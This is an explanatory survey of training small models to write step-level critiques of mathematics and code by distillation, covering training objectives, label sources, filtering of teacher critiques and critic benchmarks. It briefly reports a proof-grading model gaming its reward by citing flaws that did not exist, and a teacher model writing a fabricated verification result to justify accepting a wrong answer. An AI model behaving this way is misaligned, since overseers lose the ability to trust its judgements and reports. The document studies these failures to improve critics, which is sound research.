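# Distilling step-level critique of mathematics and code from stronger models

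## Step-level critiques and how a model learns to write them

A step-level critique is a written assessment that goes through a worked solution or program part by part and gives a reason for each judgement. Large language models can write such critiques when prompted. Since 2023, researchers have also trained smaller open models to write them, using larger models' critiques as training text. In this process, called distillation, the larger model is the teacher and the smaller one is the student. A model that writes critiques is called a critic. A good critic can filter out wrong answers, show another model where its work failed, or help people supervise systems whose output they struggle to check. Learning to critique might also make the student better at solving problems, but that claim needs separate evidence.

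### A worked example

Suppose a solver (a model that produces solutions) is given the equation 3(x − 2) = x + 8, whose answer is x = 7. The solver writes the four steps below, and a critic comments on each.

| Step | Solution | Comment | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x − 6 = x + 8 | Multiplying out the bracket gives 3x − 6. | right |
| 2 | 2x − 6 = 8 | Subtracting x from both sides leaves 2x − 6 and 8. | right |
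| 3 | 2x = 2 | Clearing the −6 means adding 6 to both sides, which gives 2x = 14. The solution subtracts 6 on the right instead. | wrong |
| 4 | x = 1 | Halving 2x = 2 does give x = 1, but 2x = 2 is false. | debatable |

The verdict is 3, the number of the first wrong step.

Step 4 is hard to judge because the division is valid but the result is still wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions that mathematicians checked by hand, therefore requires only the earliest error to be identified. Most critics in the literature do the same, so a typical critique of this solution would end after step 3.

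The notation comes from *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trains critics for mathematics. A solution is a sequence of steps s₁ … sₙ. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes c₁, j₁, …, cₖ, jₖ, a. Each cᵢ is a comment on step i, each jᵢ is a judgement of that step (1 for right, −1 for wrong), and a is the verdict. If the critic finds an error at step k, it stops there and a = k. If all n steps pass, a = −1, so −1 means "wrong" as a judgement but "nothing wrong" as a verdict. In the example, n = 4, k = 3 and a = 3. *ProcessBench* counts steps from 0, so it would number the same error 2.

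A program can score the verdict but not the comments, so a critic that flagged step 3 because "the right side should be 10" would get full marks even if that reason were wrong.

### Learning by imitation

In supervised distillation, each training example consists of a problem, a candidate solution and the teacher's critique. Training adjusts the student's parameters to maximise

log P(critique | problem, solution).

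A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this quantity is a sum of log-probabilities, one for each token of the teacher's text given everything before it. A token to which the student already assigns probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at probability 0.1 adds 2.3. Training therefore has the most effect on tokens the student was unlikely to write. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) uses the same objective but then tests the student on solving problems.

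The training objective doesn't check whether a critique is true. If the teacher accepts a wrong step, training pushes the student to accept it too, so dataset builders filter the teacher's critiques. Yang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters, to critique each step and then critique it again, either by a different method or by attacking its own first critique. They kept a solution only if the second round of judgements matched human labels at every step, and had the teacher merge the two rounds into one text. This left about 4,500 critiques. Because the human labels add information the teacher didn't have, a student that only imitates these filtered critiques can still exceed the teacher's average accuracy.

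Recent work changes which solutions are critiqued and which model critiques them. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher lists all the errors it finds in solutions that students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters wrote during training. The critiques therefore address mistakes those students actually make, and the aim is a better solver. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) criticizes critique training for relying heavily on stronger models or human experts. Instead, it has a reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering) critique its own solutions, then trains the model on the critiques that pass a filter.

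### Learning from verdicts

Reinforcement learning does not require text from a teacher. The critic samples its own critiques, and each one earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches a trusted label and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues use this reward with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

Any such algorithm has to know whether a reward is better or worse than usual for that input. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict the reward, typically one about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of outputs for the same input and compares them with one another:

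advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the critic writes five critiques of the algebra solution, with verdicts 3, −1, −1, 4 and 2. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The correct critique gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. The update makes the correct critique more probable and the other four less probable. To keep training stable, the method caps how much any single update can exploit an advantage and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

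If all five critiques had reached verdict 3, or all five had failed, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. GRPO can only strengthen something the critic already does some of the time, which is one good reason to start with imitation and use reinforcement learning afterwards, as Yang and colleagues do.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. When a critique identifies the right step for a bad reason, training therefore reinforces the reason along with the verdict. Asking for a step number instead of "right" or "wrong" makes lucky guesses rarer but does not rule them out.

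### Where the labels come from

Both the filter and the reward depend on labels, which are verdicts from outside the critic that training treats as correct. Labels have four common sources.

Human annotators are the most direct source of step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the dataset they stopped at the first negative step. They saw the final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of test questions. The team also chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that its current model scored highly, because these were the most useful for training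 it. Human labelling is expensive, which is why the other sources exist.

Checking a solution's final answer against a known one is easy, but it doesn't show which step failed, and it misses flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset) and in 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH). At least for the open models of 2024 that wrote these solutions, a correct answer to a hard problem was not reliable evidence of correct reasoning.

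Unit tests serve the same purpose for code. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) count a program as correct if it passes every test supplied with the task. The label again applies to the whole program, and a program can be labelled correct despite errors that the tests miss.

Monte Carlo labeling estimates step labels from final answers. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cuts a solution off after a given step and has a model, called the completer, finish it N times. The soft label for the step is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise.

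Suppose we sample N = 8 continuations from each step in the example. From step 2 (2x − 6 = 8), perhaps seven of the eight reach x = 7, so the soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. From step 3 (2x = 2), most continuations will halve both sides and answer 1. If all eight do, both labels are 0 and correctly mark step 3 as the first error.

But suppose one continuation substitutes x = 1 into the original equation, gets −3 instead of 9, starts again and reaches 7. The soft label becomes 0.125, the hard label becomes 1, and a wrong step now counts as right. A correct step can just as easily be labeled wrong, because on a hard problem the completer may fail all eight times to finish the solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the underlying problem to the method estimating the chance of future success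 from a step, rather than whether the step is correct.

How much this matters depends on the difficulty of the problems. Wang, Li and colleagues compared hard labels with their own hand labels for 160 steps from GSM8K, a small sample of easy problems, and found 86% agreement at N = 4. Agreement fell as N grew, apparently because more attempts produce more lucky recoveries. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test by training 7-billion-parameter models on labels from different sources and measuring error-location F1 on *ProcessBench*. This F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at finding the first wrong step in flawed solutions and its accuracy at reporting no error in correct ones.

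| Source of training labels | Solutions labelled | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Training on Monte Carlo labels gives the best results on grade-school problems but much worse results on olympiad ones. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on them accepted only 54% of fully correct solutions, against 86% for the model trained on human labels, as one would expect if many correct steps had been labeled "wrong". But the human labels cover a different set of solutions, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

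Researchers have found ways to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues keep a solution only if the Monte Carlo label and the judge model agree on where the error is. This discards about 60% of the data, but training on the rest works as well as training on all of the judge's labels. Yang and colleagues accept a step as the first error only if every continuation from it and from each later step fails, and more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeed. Monte Carlo labeling also requires many generations, since eight continuations for each of four steps means 32 for one short solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number with a binary search, which tests a step in the middle and then searches only the half that must contain the first error.

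*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors, and that a model trained on automatically inferred pseudo-labels did very badly at this task. Formal verification software, which checks deductions mechanically, is a newer source of step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites work from the same year that uses such software to train step-level verifiers without human annotation.

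### Critics and process reward models

The models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison are process reward models, which, unlike the critics discussed so far, give each step a score and usually write nothing. Lightman and colleagues get the scores for all the steps from a single pass over the solution, whereas a critic has to generate its comments token by token. A process reward model can still locate errors if we set a threshold, say 0.5, and report the first step that scores below it. On the algebra example, it might output 0.98, 0.97 and 0.04. This takes little compute and works well for ranking many candidate solutions, but the solver can't learn from the scores that the right side should have been 14.

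Critique models and process reward models are not sharply distinct. Training a process reward model on a large model's step judgements is also distillation, as *SCAN* (2025) points out, but without the explanations. *StepWiser* (2025), by contrast, trains a judge to write out its reasoning about each step, using reinforcement learning on Monte Carlo labels.

### Early history, 2022 to 2024

The first large effort to train critics used critiques written by people instead of distillation. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models at OpenAI on these critiques, which were mostly of text summaries. People who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. The study found no clear sign that models' written critiques caught up with their ability to tell good answers from bad as the models grew. In 2023 Lightman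 and colleagues collected step labels for competition mathematics at scale. Later that year Luo and colleagues tested models on critiquing mathematics, code and factual answers, and found that only large ones did noticeably better than guessing, so small models would need training to be useful critics.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherd*, trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on feedback from online communities and paid annotators. *Prometheus* (2023) and *UltraFeedback* (2023) instead trained open critics of 7 and 13 billion parameters on datasets built with GPT-4, according to *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024). These critics assessed general chat and instruction-following more than chains of deduction. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, applied critique to individual steps in mathematics. They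 told GPT-4-turbo which steps were right or wrong, asked it only to explain why, and trained a model on 30,000 of the resulting critiques before training it as an ordinary scorer. OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a critic for code, in the same year.

### What the evidence has to answer

There is reason to doubt that a critic trained only to imitate its teacher will catch errors the teacher misses. Labels can help the student surpass the teacher, either by filtering the teacher's critiques or by providing a reward for the student directly. A fair test runs both models on the same solutions. It also separates the gains from the teacher's critiques from the gains from the labels, because if a critic beats its teacher after training on 40,000 human-labelled solutions, part of the improvement comes from the human labels.

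Does learning to critique make a model better at solving problems? To find out, critique training should be compared with training on worked solutions to the same problems from an equally strong teacher. Even then, an improvement is hard to interpret, because critiques often contain part of the correct solution, as the comment on step 3 in the example does with the line 2x = 14. The student may have learned to judge, or it may just have seen more correct algebra. Most published experiments on either question use open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from 2024 and 2025, which are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

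## How accurate the teacher-written critiques are

The value of distilled critiques depends on how often the teacher was right. Few researchers have checked the training critiques by reading them, and those who have used small samples. The most direct audit found mistakes in about one in five critiques.

### How researchers ask for a critique

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models on critiques of many different solutions to a single problem. They told the teacher to act as a mathematics expert, identify the key concepts and the correct approach, and then check each step of the student's solution. If the solution was wrong, the teacher had to point out the errors and supply a correct one. Each critique had to end with "Conclusion: right" or "Conclusion: wrong".

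The prompt contains the problem and the candidate solution but not the known answer, so the teacher must work out whether the solution is right. The teacher comments on every step but gives a verdict only on the solution as a whole. The prompt that Wang, Yue and Chen printed for critique fine-tuning is looser. It requires GPT-4o to explain briefly whether the student's answer is correct, but not to check each step.

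### What people found when they read the critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen had GPT-4o critique 50,000 solutions from WebInstruct, a collection of questions from educational websites, about 65% of them mathematical. They read 50 of the critiques and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%. Some faulted correct steps, some missed errors, and some gave imprecise explanations. The paper doesn't count each kind separately, which matters because a missed error is much worse than an imprecise explanation. The sample is also small. If ten of the 50 critiques were faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty critiques in the whole set runs from about 11% to 33%, or from 5,500 to 16,500 critiques.

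Two other figures in the paper suggest that GPT-4o made mistakes. Wang, Yue and Chen say that over half of the solutions in this dataset are wrong, but GPT-4o judged about 56% of all the solutions correct. If both figures are right, at least 6% of the critiques accept a wrong solution.

The paper prints two of the bad critiques. In the first, the solution correctly explains that an argument about random points on a high-dimensional sphere is flawed because it draws the points from the wrong distribution. GPT-4o calls this explanation "on the right track" and restates it, but then concludes that the solution is "wrong".

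In the second, the task is to find the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5. In the quadratic formula, 4ac should be 4 × 43/5 × 28/5 = 192.64. The solution uses 238 instead and ends with (−5 ± i√4191)/86, but the correct roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86. GPT-4o's critique repeats the 238, fills a gap in the algebra with a meaningless product of square roots, and says the answer "must be correct". Wang, Yue and Chen noticed that the last step was wrong, but their own correction keeps the 238 and also gives wrong roots. If people who were looking for mistakes missed this one, the 20% may be too low.

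Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, checked individual steps instead of whole critiques. They judged 788 steps from 75 solutions without seeing the teacher's judgements. A single critique by Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, agreed with them on 76% of the steps. Some of the disagreement may be about steps that follow an earlier error, where the right judgement is debatable, as in step 4 of the algebra example.

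Wang, Nie and colleagues report how many critiques they discarded on four problems. Ten open models each wrote ten solutions per problem, and seven proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic critiqued all 100. That made 700 critiques per problem, from which the team removed those it considered incorrect or inconsistent. The table also shows how well a 7-billion-parameter solver did on each problem over 100 attempts.

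| Problem | Solver's score (of 100) | Critiques removed | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common divisors of 9240 and 13860 | 93 | 16 | 2.3% |
| Circle through three points | 83 | 22 | 3.1% |
| Wind pressure on a sail | 49 | 43 | 6.1% |
| 2023rd derivative of xeˣ | 10 | 68 | 9.7% |

The team removed more critiques for problems that were harder for the solver, though four problems are too few to establish a pattern. These shares are lower than 20%, but they are based on a filter's rejections rather than a careful reader's judgment. The study doesn't explain how the filter worked. After filtering, the team dropped the longest and shortest critiques and sampled the rest down to 600 per problem.

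### A check that comes out wrong

The study's appendix prints one training example in full, and its critique is badly wrong. In the example problem, the pressure of the wind on a sail is P = kAV³, where A is the sail's area and V is the wind speed. A wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, so k = 1/256. The task is to find the wind speed that exerts 32 pounds on 4 square feet.

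The solution correctly reaches V³ = 2048, then gives the cube root as 12. The teacher marks every step correct, including the last, and tests the answer by putting V = 12 back into the formula:

(1728 × 4)/256 = 32.

But 1728 × 4 is 6912, and 6912/256 is 27. A wind of 12 miles per hour therefore exerts 27 pounds, and the correct speed is about 12.7 miles per hour. Putting the answer back into the formula would have exposed the error if the teacher had done the arithmetic correctly. The teacher instead wrote down the number the problem required, rather than the number the calculation gives, and concluded "right".

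A filter that compared verdicts with reference answers would have dropped this critique. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same problem and gives its stored reference answer as 12.8, so the critique's verdict that 12 is right conflicts with the label. If the printed example was in the final training set, the team's filter either didn't make this comparison or made it too loosely.

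A strict comparison would have caused a different problem, because 12.8 isn't accurate either. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that 12.7 is closer. When they sampled 128 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% were 12.8. A filter that requires an exact match would label all the 12.7 solutions wrong, so it would discard critiques that correctly accept them and keep critiques that report a nonexistent error. Allowing a difference of 1% would solve this case, since 12.7 is within 1% of 12.8 and 12 is not.

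### Filtering on the verdict

The simplest filter keeps a critique if its verdict matches the label. Suppose a teacher critiques 200 flawed solutions, with these invented results:

| What the teacher does | Critiques | Kept if "wrong" is enough | Kept if the first wrong step must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the first error and explains it correctly | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Finds the right step but gives a false reason | 20 | 20 | 20 |
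| Blames a correct step | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Accepts the solution | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 140 |
| Share with faulty reasoning | 40% | 29% | 14% |

The looser filter keeps all 30 critiques that mark a correct step as the error, because "wrong" is still the right verdict on a flawed solution. Requiring the correct step number removes them, but keeps the 20 that name the right step and give a false reason. Critiques of correct solutions are harder to filter, because a critique can reach the right verdict, "no error", and still contain any number of false comments.

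*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compares the two kinds of filter on real data. Filtering on step labels left 65,000 critiques, and filtering on the final verdict left 128,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set was substantially better at guiding a search for correct solutions than one trained on the larger set.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into a problem when they used reinforcement learning to train a model to grade proofs. The model could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. So they trained a second model, on experts' ratings of critiques, to check whether the cited flaws were real and justified the score. Adding the second model's rating to the reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy of the scores stayed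 the same, so a filter on scores could not have detected the improvement. But because the second model's ratings were both part of the reward and the measure of quality, they may overstate the improvement.

Labels based on final answers have a further weakness, because teachers may also rely on the final answer. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), researchers planted errors in 720 solutions and asked language models to judge them. Errors that left the final answer correct barely lowered the models' acceptance rate. Changing only the final number cut acceptance to 18% for V4-Flash and 34% for Qwen3.6. When the wrong number was also carried through the reasoning, acceptance rose to 25% and 54%, although more of the solution was wrong. Critiques from teachers like these would often pass an answer-based filter while missing errors in the middle of a solution.

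Such errors aren't always serious. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 reasoning traces that contained an error but ended with the right answer. Only two lacked a valid argument for that answer. In the other 22, the model repaired the error, made it on a path it was only exploring, made it in a side claim, or reached a result that the error didn't affect. A critic that ignored all 24 errors would do little harm if it were used to pick correct answers, but it would be unreliable for judging which steps are true.

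### Filtering by agreement

Several critiques of the same solution can be checked against one another without any labels. Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 critiques from one teacher, took a majority vote on each step, and kept a critique whose judgements matched the majority throughout. This raised agreement with the researchers' own judgements from 76% to 89% of steps. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter student to write explanations, and it reached an error-location F1 of 65.7 on *ProcessBench* with the filtered critiques, compared with 59.8 with single critiques.

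Voting also did better than showing the teacher the known answer, which scored 63.2. Rahman and colleagues think that seeing the answer biases the teacher towards passing flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and faulting sound steps in solutions that don't. The experiment with planted errors makes this plausible, but a gap of 2.5 points on one benchmark is modest evidence. Voting would probably catch a slip like 6912/256 = 32, since most independent attempts are unlikely to repeat it, but it can't catch a misunderstanding that most attempts share.

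MultiCritique, the pipeline in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, combines critiques from four teachers. GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B each list the flaws they find, giving the location, description, suggested fix and severity of each. They don't discuss the solution, because early trials showed that models are easily influenced by one another's critiques. GPT-4 then sorts every point into one of seven quality categories and merges the good points into one critique. Unlike a vote, this process can keep a correct point that only one teacher raised, but it can also keep a false point that GPT-4 judges to be correct.

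The measured benefit of merging the teachers' critiques is small. Students trained on the merged critiques scored 5.17 out of 10 for critique quality, against 5.07 for students trained on GPT-4-Turbo's critiques alone and 4.84 to 5.01 for the other three teachers. GPT-4 also graded the students, and most of the data is neither mathematics nor code.

### Filtering by revision

Researchers can also test whether a critique helps a model fix the solution. *MMC* (2025), which trains critics for problems with images, has a model revise each flawed solution ten times using the critique. It keeps the critique if at least three revisions reach the known answer. AutoMathCritique and SCRIT, two other pipelines for training critics, also evaluate critiques by the corrections they lead to.

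This measures a critique's usefulness, which isn't quite the same as its accuracy. The model may ignore a bad critique and solve the problem itself, or copy the answer from a critique whose explanation is wrong. *Critique-RL* (2025) used GPT-4o, with reference solutions, to rate 600 of a trained critic's critiques, all of which had led to a correct revision. GPT-4o found that 96.2% had judged the original solution correctly and rated 93.3% as high quality, which leaves about 40 that led to a correct revision without being rated high quality. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore adds a second check, for whether the critique was relevant and useful as guidance.

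Testing critiques by revision can still improve on a teacher's judgment alone. For its reinforcement-learning data, MultiCritique had GPT-4 decide which of two critiques was better. Four small models then made eight revisions each from both critiques, and MultiCritique kept the pair only if the critique GPT-4 preferred led to better revisions. Reinforcement learning raised the student's critique quality from 5.71 to 6.07 with this filter but lowered it to 4.84 without it, which suggests that many of GPT-4's preferences were wrong.

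Human step labels, like those Yang and colleagues used, are the strictest filter where they exist. Where only final answers are available, it makes sense to combine an answer check with step-by-step voting, because the two miss different errors. None of these studies compares all three filters on the same critiques.

### What a student can inherit

In the sail example, imitating the teacher makes the student more likely to write "32" after "(1728 × 4)/256 =". One such error among thousands of correct calculations probably does little damage, but bad habits are a bigger risk. If teachers often write out a check whose result they have already assumed, the student can learn to do the same, and its critiques will look more careful than they are. The student could also learn to trust any solution with a plausible final answer.

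There is little direct evidence of how much errors in the critiques matter. When Wang, Yue and Chen replaced GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as teacher, their student's average problem-solving score fell from 57.1 to 52.0, but the two teachers differ in more than their error rates. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) better isolates the effect of the critiques' content. Its student sees a critique as part of the input while learning to write an improved answer. In a test with about 10,000 training examples, relevant critiques beat a generic placeholder by 5 points on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, while irrelevant critiques did worse than the placeholder. However, irrelevance is a cruder fault than most of those in the audits.

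Wang, Yang and colleagues tested wrong labels instead of wrong critiques, using reinforcement learning on the sail problem alone. The model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark reached 74.8% with 12.8 as the reference answer and 73.4% with the more accurate 12.7. It reached only 57.0% with 4, a wrong answer the model could learn to give, and 64.4% with an absurd number that the model never produced. If imitation works the same way, a believable false check in training data does more harm than obvious nonsense.

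## Benchmarks that measure critique, and what they miss

Almost every benchmark for critics compares the verdict with a label and ignores the explanation. The score then depends on where the labels came from and which formula combines the results. The formula can matter so much that, on one well-known benchmark, a critic that called every answer wrong would outscore most of the models tested.

### Two benchmarks called CriticBench

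Two research teams each released a benchmark called CriticBench. The first, from Luo and colleagues in 2023, contains about 3,000 answers to questions from GSM8K, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and TruthfulQA (factual questions). Google's PaLM-2 models wrote the answers, and a program labelled them by comparing them with known answers or, for code, by running unit tests. The critic analyses each answer and then judges it correct or incorrect, and the benchmark scores only that judgement.

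Luo and colleagues made the test hard by looking for wrong answers that would fool a critic. They sampled 64 answers per question, or 100 for code. In mathematics, they used the wrong answer that the model gave most often. For code, they used failing programs that passed the most tests. They also preferred questions on which the right answer and the most common wrong answer were about equally frequent. Models had particular trouble judging their own answers, and they were least accurate on the questions they were most uncertain about. Still, having models check their answers before presenting them cut errors on mathematical word problems by 9.55% on average.

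*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) is broader, with about 3,800 answers to questions from 15 datasets in mathematics, code, commonsense, symbolic reasoning and algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. Eight models from the Llama, Vicuna and GPT families generated the answers. After an automatic check against the known answers, GPT-4 looked for faulty reasoning behind correct results, and people settled any disagreements.

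This benchmark gives each model three tasks. The model answers the questions itself (generate), judges the fixed set of answers (critique), and rewrites those answers using its own critiques (correct). Lin and colleagues score generation and correction by accuracy. They score critique by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that the model flags).

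Two reference values help in reading the results. In the fixed set, 48.37% of the answers are correct, so a model that changed nothing would score 48.37 for correction. The other 51.63% are wrong, so a critic that flipped a coin would have a precision of 51.63% and a recall of 50%:

F1 = 2 × 51.63 × 50 / (51.63 + 50) = 50.80.

With examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.04 for critique and 69.96 for correction. Llama 2 70B scored 52.48 and 46.93, so its corrections did more harm than good. Among the 17 models, those better at solving problems also tended to be better at critiquing and correcting answers. Lin and colleagues also found early evidence that critique training works. Without examples in the prompt, two 13-billion-parameter models trained to critique, Auto-J (65.29) and UltraCM (61.11), beat GPT-3.5 (51.44).

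But 50.80 is easy to beat. A critic that called every answer wrong would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 68.1, higher than either trained critic and higher than every model except GPT-4 in the tests with examples. A good score can therefore partly reflect how readily a model calls answers wrong, which varies with the prompt. Vicuna-13B flagged 22% of the answers when asked for a bare judgement and under 5% when asked to analyse them first.

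### ProcessBench and error-location F1

ProcessBench is harder to game because the critic must give the number of the first wrong step. Zheng and colleagues took problems from four datasets and had twelve open Qwen and Llama models solve them. They chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but annotators found errors in many of the solutions with right answers.

| Source | Level | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | Flawed solutions on which the first three annotators agreed |
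|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 207 | 193 | 66.7% |
| MATH | competition | 594 | 406 | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 661 | 339 | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 759 | 241 | 47.8% |

The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and could see a reference solution. Three of them judged each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more annotators, one at a time, and discarded the solution if no three gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of the solutions. The benchmark therefore lacks the solutions that experts found hardest to judge, so critics probably look better on it than they would in practice.

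The annotators counted wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts, and missing conditions or justifications as errors. A step that omits a necessary condition or justification can be an error even if its conclusion is true.

Error-location F1 combines accuracy on correct solutions with accuracy on flawed ones. Suppose one critic accepts 90% of correct solutions but finds the first error in only 30% of flawed ones, while another gets 60% on both. Both have an ordinary average of 60, but their F1 scores differ:

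2 × 90 × 30 / (90 + 30) = 45

2 × 60 × 60 / (60 + 60) = 60.

Even if the first critic accepted every correct solution, its F1 would rise only to 46.2. A critic scores 0 if it never reports an error or always reports one. Some real models come close to never reporting one. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every correct solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, for an F1 of 26.8.

When Zheng and colleagues published the benchmark in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini led with an average of 87.9 over the four sources. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, scored 71.5, GPT-4o 61.9 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 61.2. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained a process reward model without labels, using a language model's probabilities to decide where an error was most plausible. It located errors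 up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model used directly as a judge.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on how the critic's answers are sampled. The 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct comes from a majority vote over eight critiques. With a single critique, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, the same model averages 58.5. Yang and colleagues, who used it as their teacher, drew one random sample with a slightly different prompt, and their results average 52.4. For QwQ-32B-Preview, moving from eight votes to one critique lowers the average from 71.5 to 49.1. If a student's score comes from one paper and its teacher's from another, a lead of several points may come entirely from differences in sampling or prompts.

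### Harder problems

ProcessBench uses solutions from open models of 2024, and most of its problems have short final answers. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test built from 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A step fails if it is wrong, poorly justified or derived from an earlier mistake.

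Models that do reasonably well on ProcessBench do badly here. The table gives error-location F1, with one critique per solution for the two language models.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (a process reward model) | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 58.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 55.1 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7, and the best open model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 60.6. When the critics judged every step, the weaker ones failed mainly by accepting nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B was similarly lenient when locating errors. Its published averages imply that it accepted about 98% of correct solutions and found the first error in about 1% of incorrect ones.

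Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for random guessing, but this is too high when the critic must locate the error. The solutions average 9.3 steps. A critic that flipped a coin between "no error" and a randomly chosen step would be right about 50% of the time on correct solutions and 5% on flawed ones, which gives an F1 of about 10. A score of 37 is therefore poor but well above chance.

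Scores also depend on the instructions. GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when it judged every step and a program then picked out the first one marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from the same change, but several weaker models got worse. Longer reasoning helped too, raising gpt-oss-120B's score at judging individual steps from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over many quick judgements hardly helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B, although voting had improved the training critiques of Rahman and colleagues.

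The study also argues that checking a solution is easier than producing one, because GPT-5, Gemini and Claude were right more often when judging their own steps than when writing them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that gets 60% of its steps right can judge 60% of them correctly by accepting them all. The comparison shows only that the models did better than if they had accepted every step.

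### Planted errors and agents

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to find which kinds of error models miss. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o plant faults in them, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a confident false statement. The benchmark has 6,216 items in nine categories, one of which instead tests whether models accept different correct solutions to the same problem. People checked a tenth of the items and approved over 92% of the changes, so some of the unchecked items are probably flawed. People scored 83.8 on the benchmark, while the best models of early 2025 scored 68.8.

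The score averages one F1 for right steps and another for wrong steps, which favours lenient models more than error-location F1 does. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, recognised 95.5% of right steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones. It still scored 60.0, whereas the harmonic mean of those two accuracies is 34.7.

PRMBench has two limitations as a test of trained critics. Some of the steps it labels as errors are only redundant, so a critic loses marks for accepting a step that is true but unnecessary. Critics trained on PRM800K may also have seen the original solutions that PRMBench is based on. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore excludes all models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison, which would rule out many of the critics trained on human labels.

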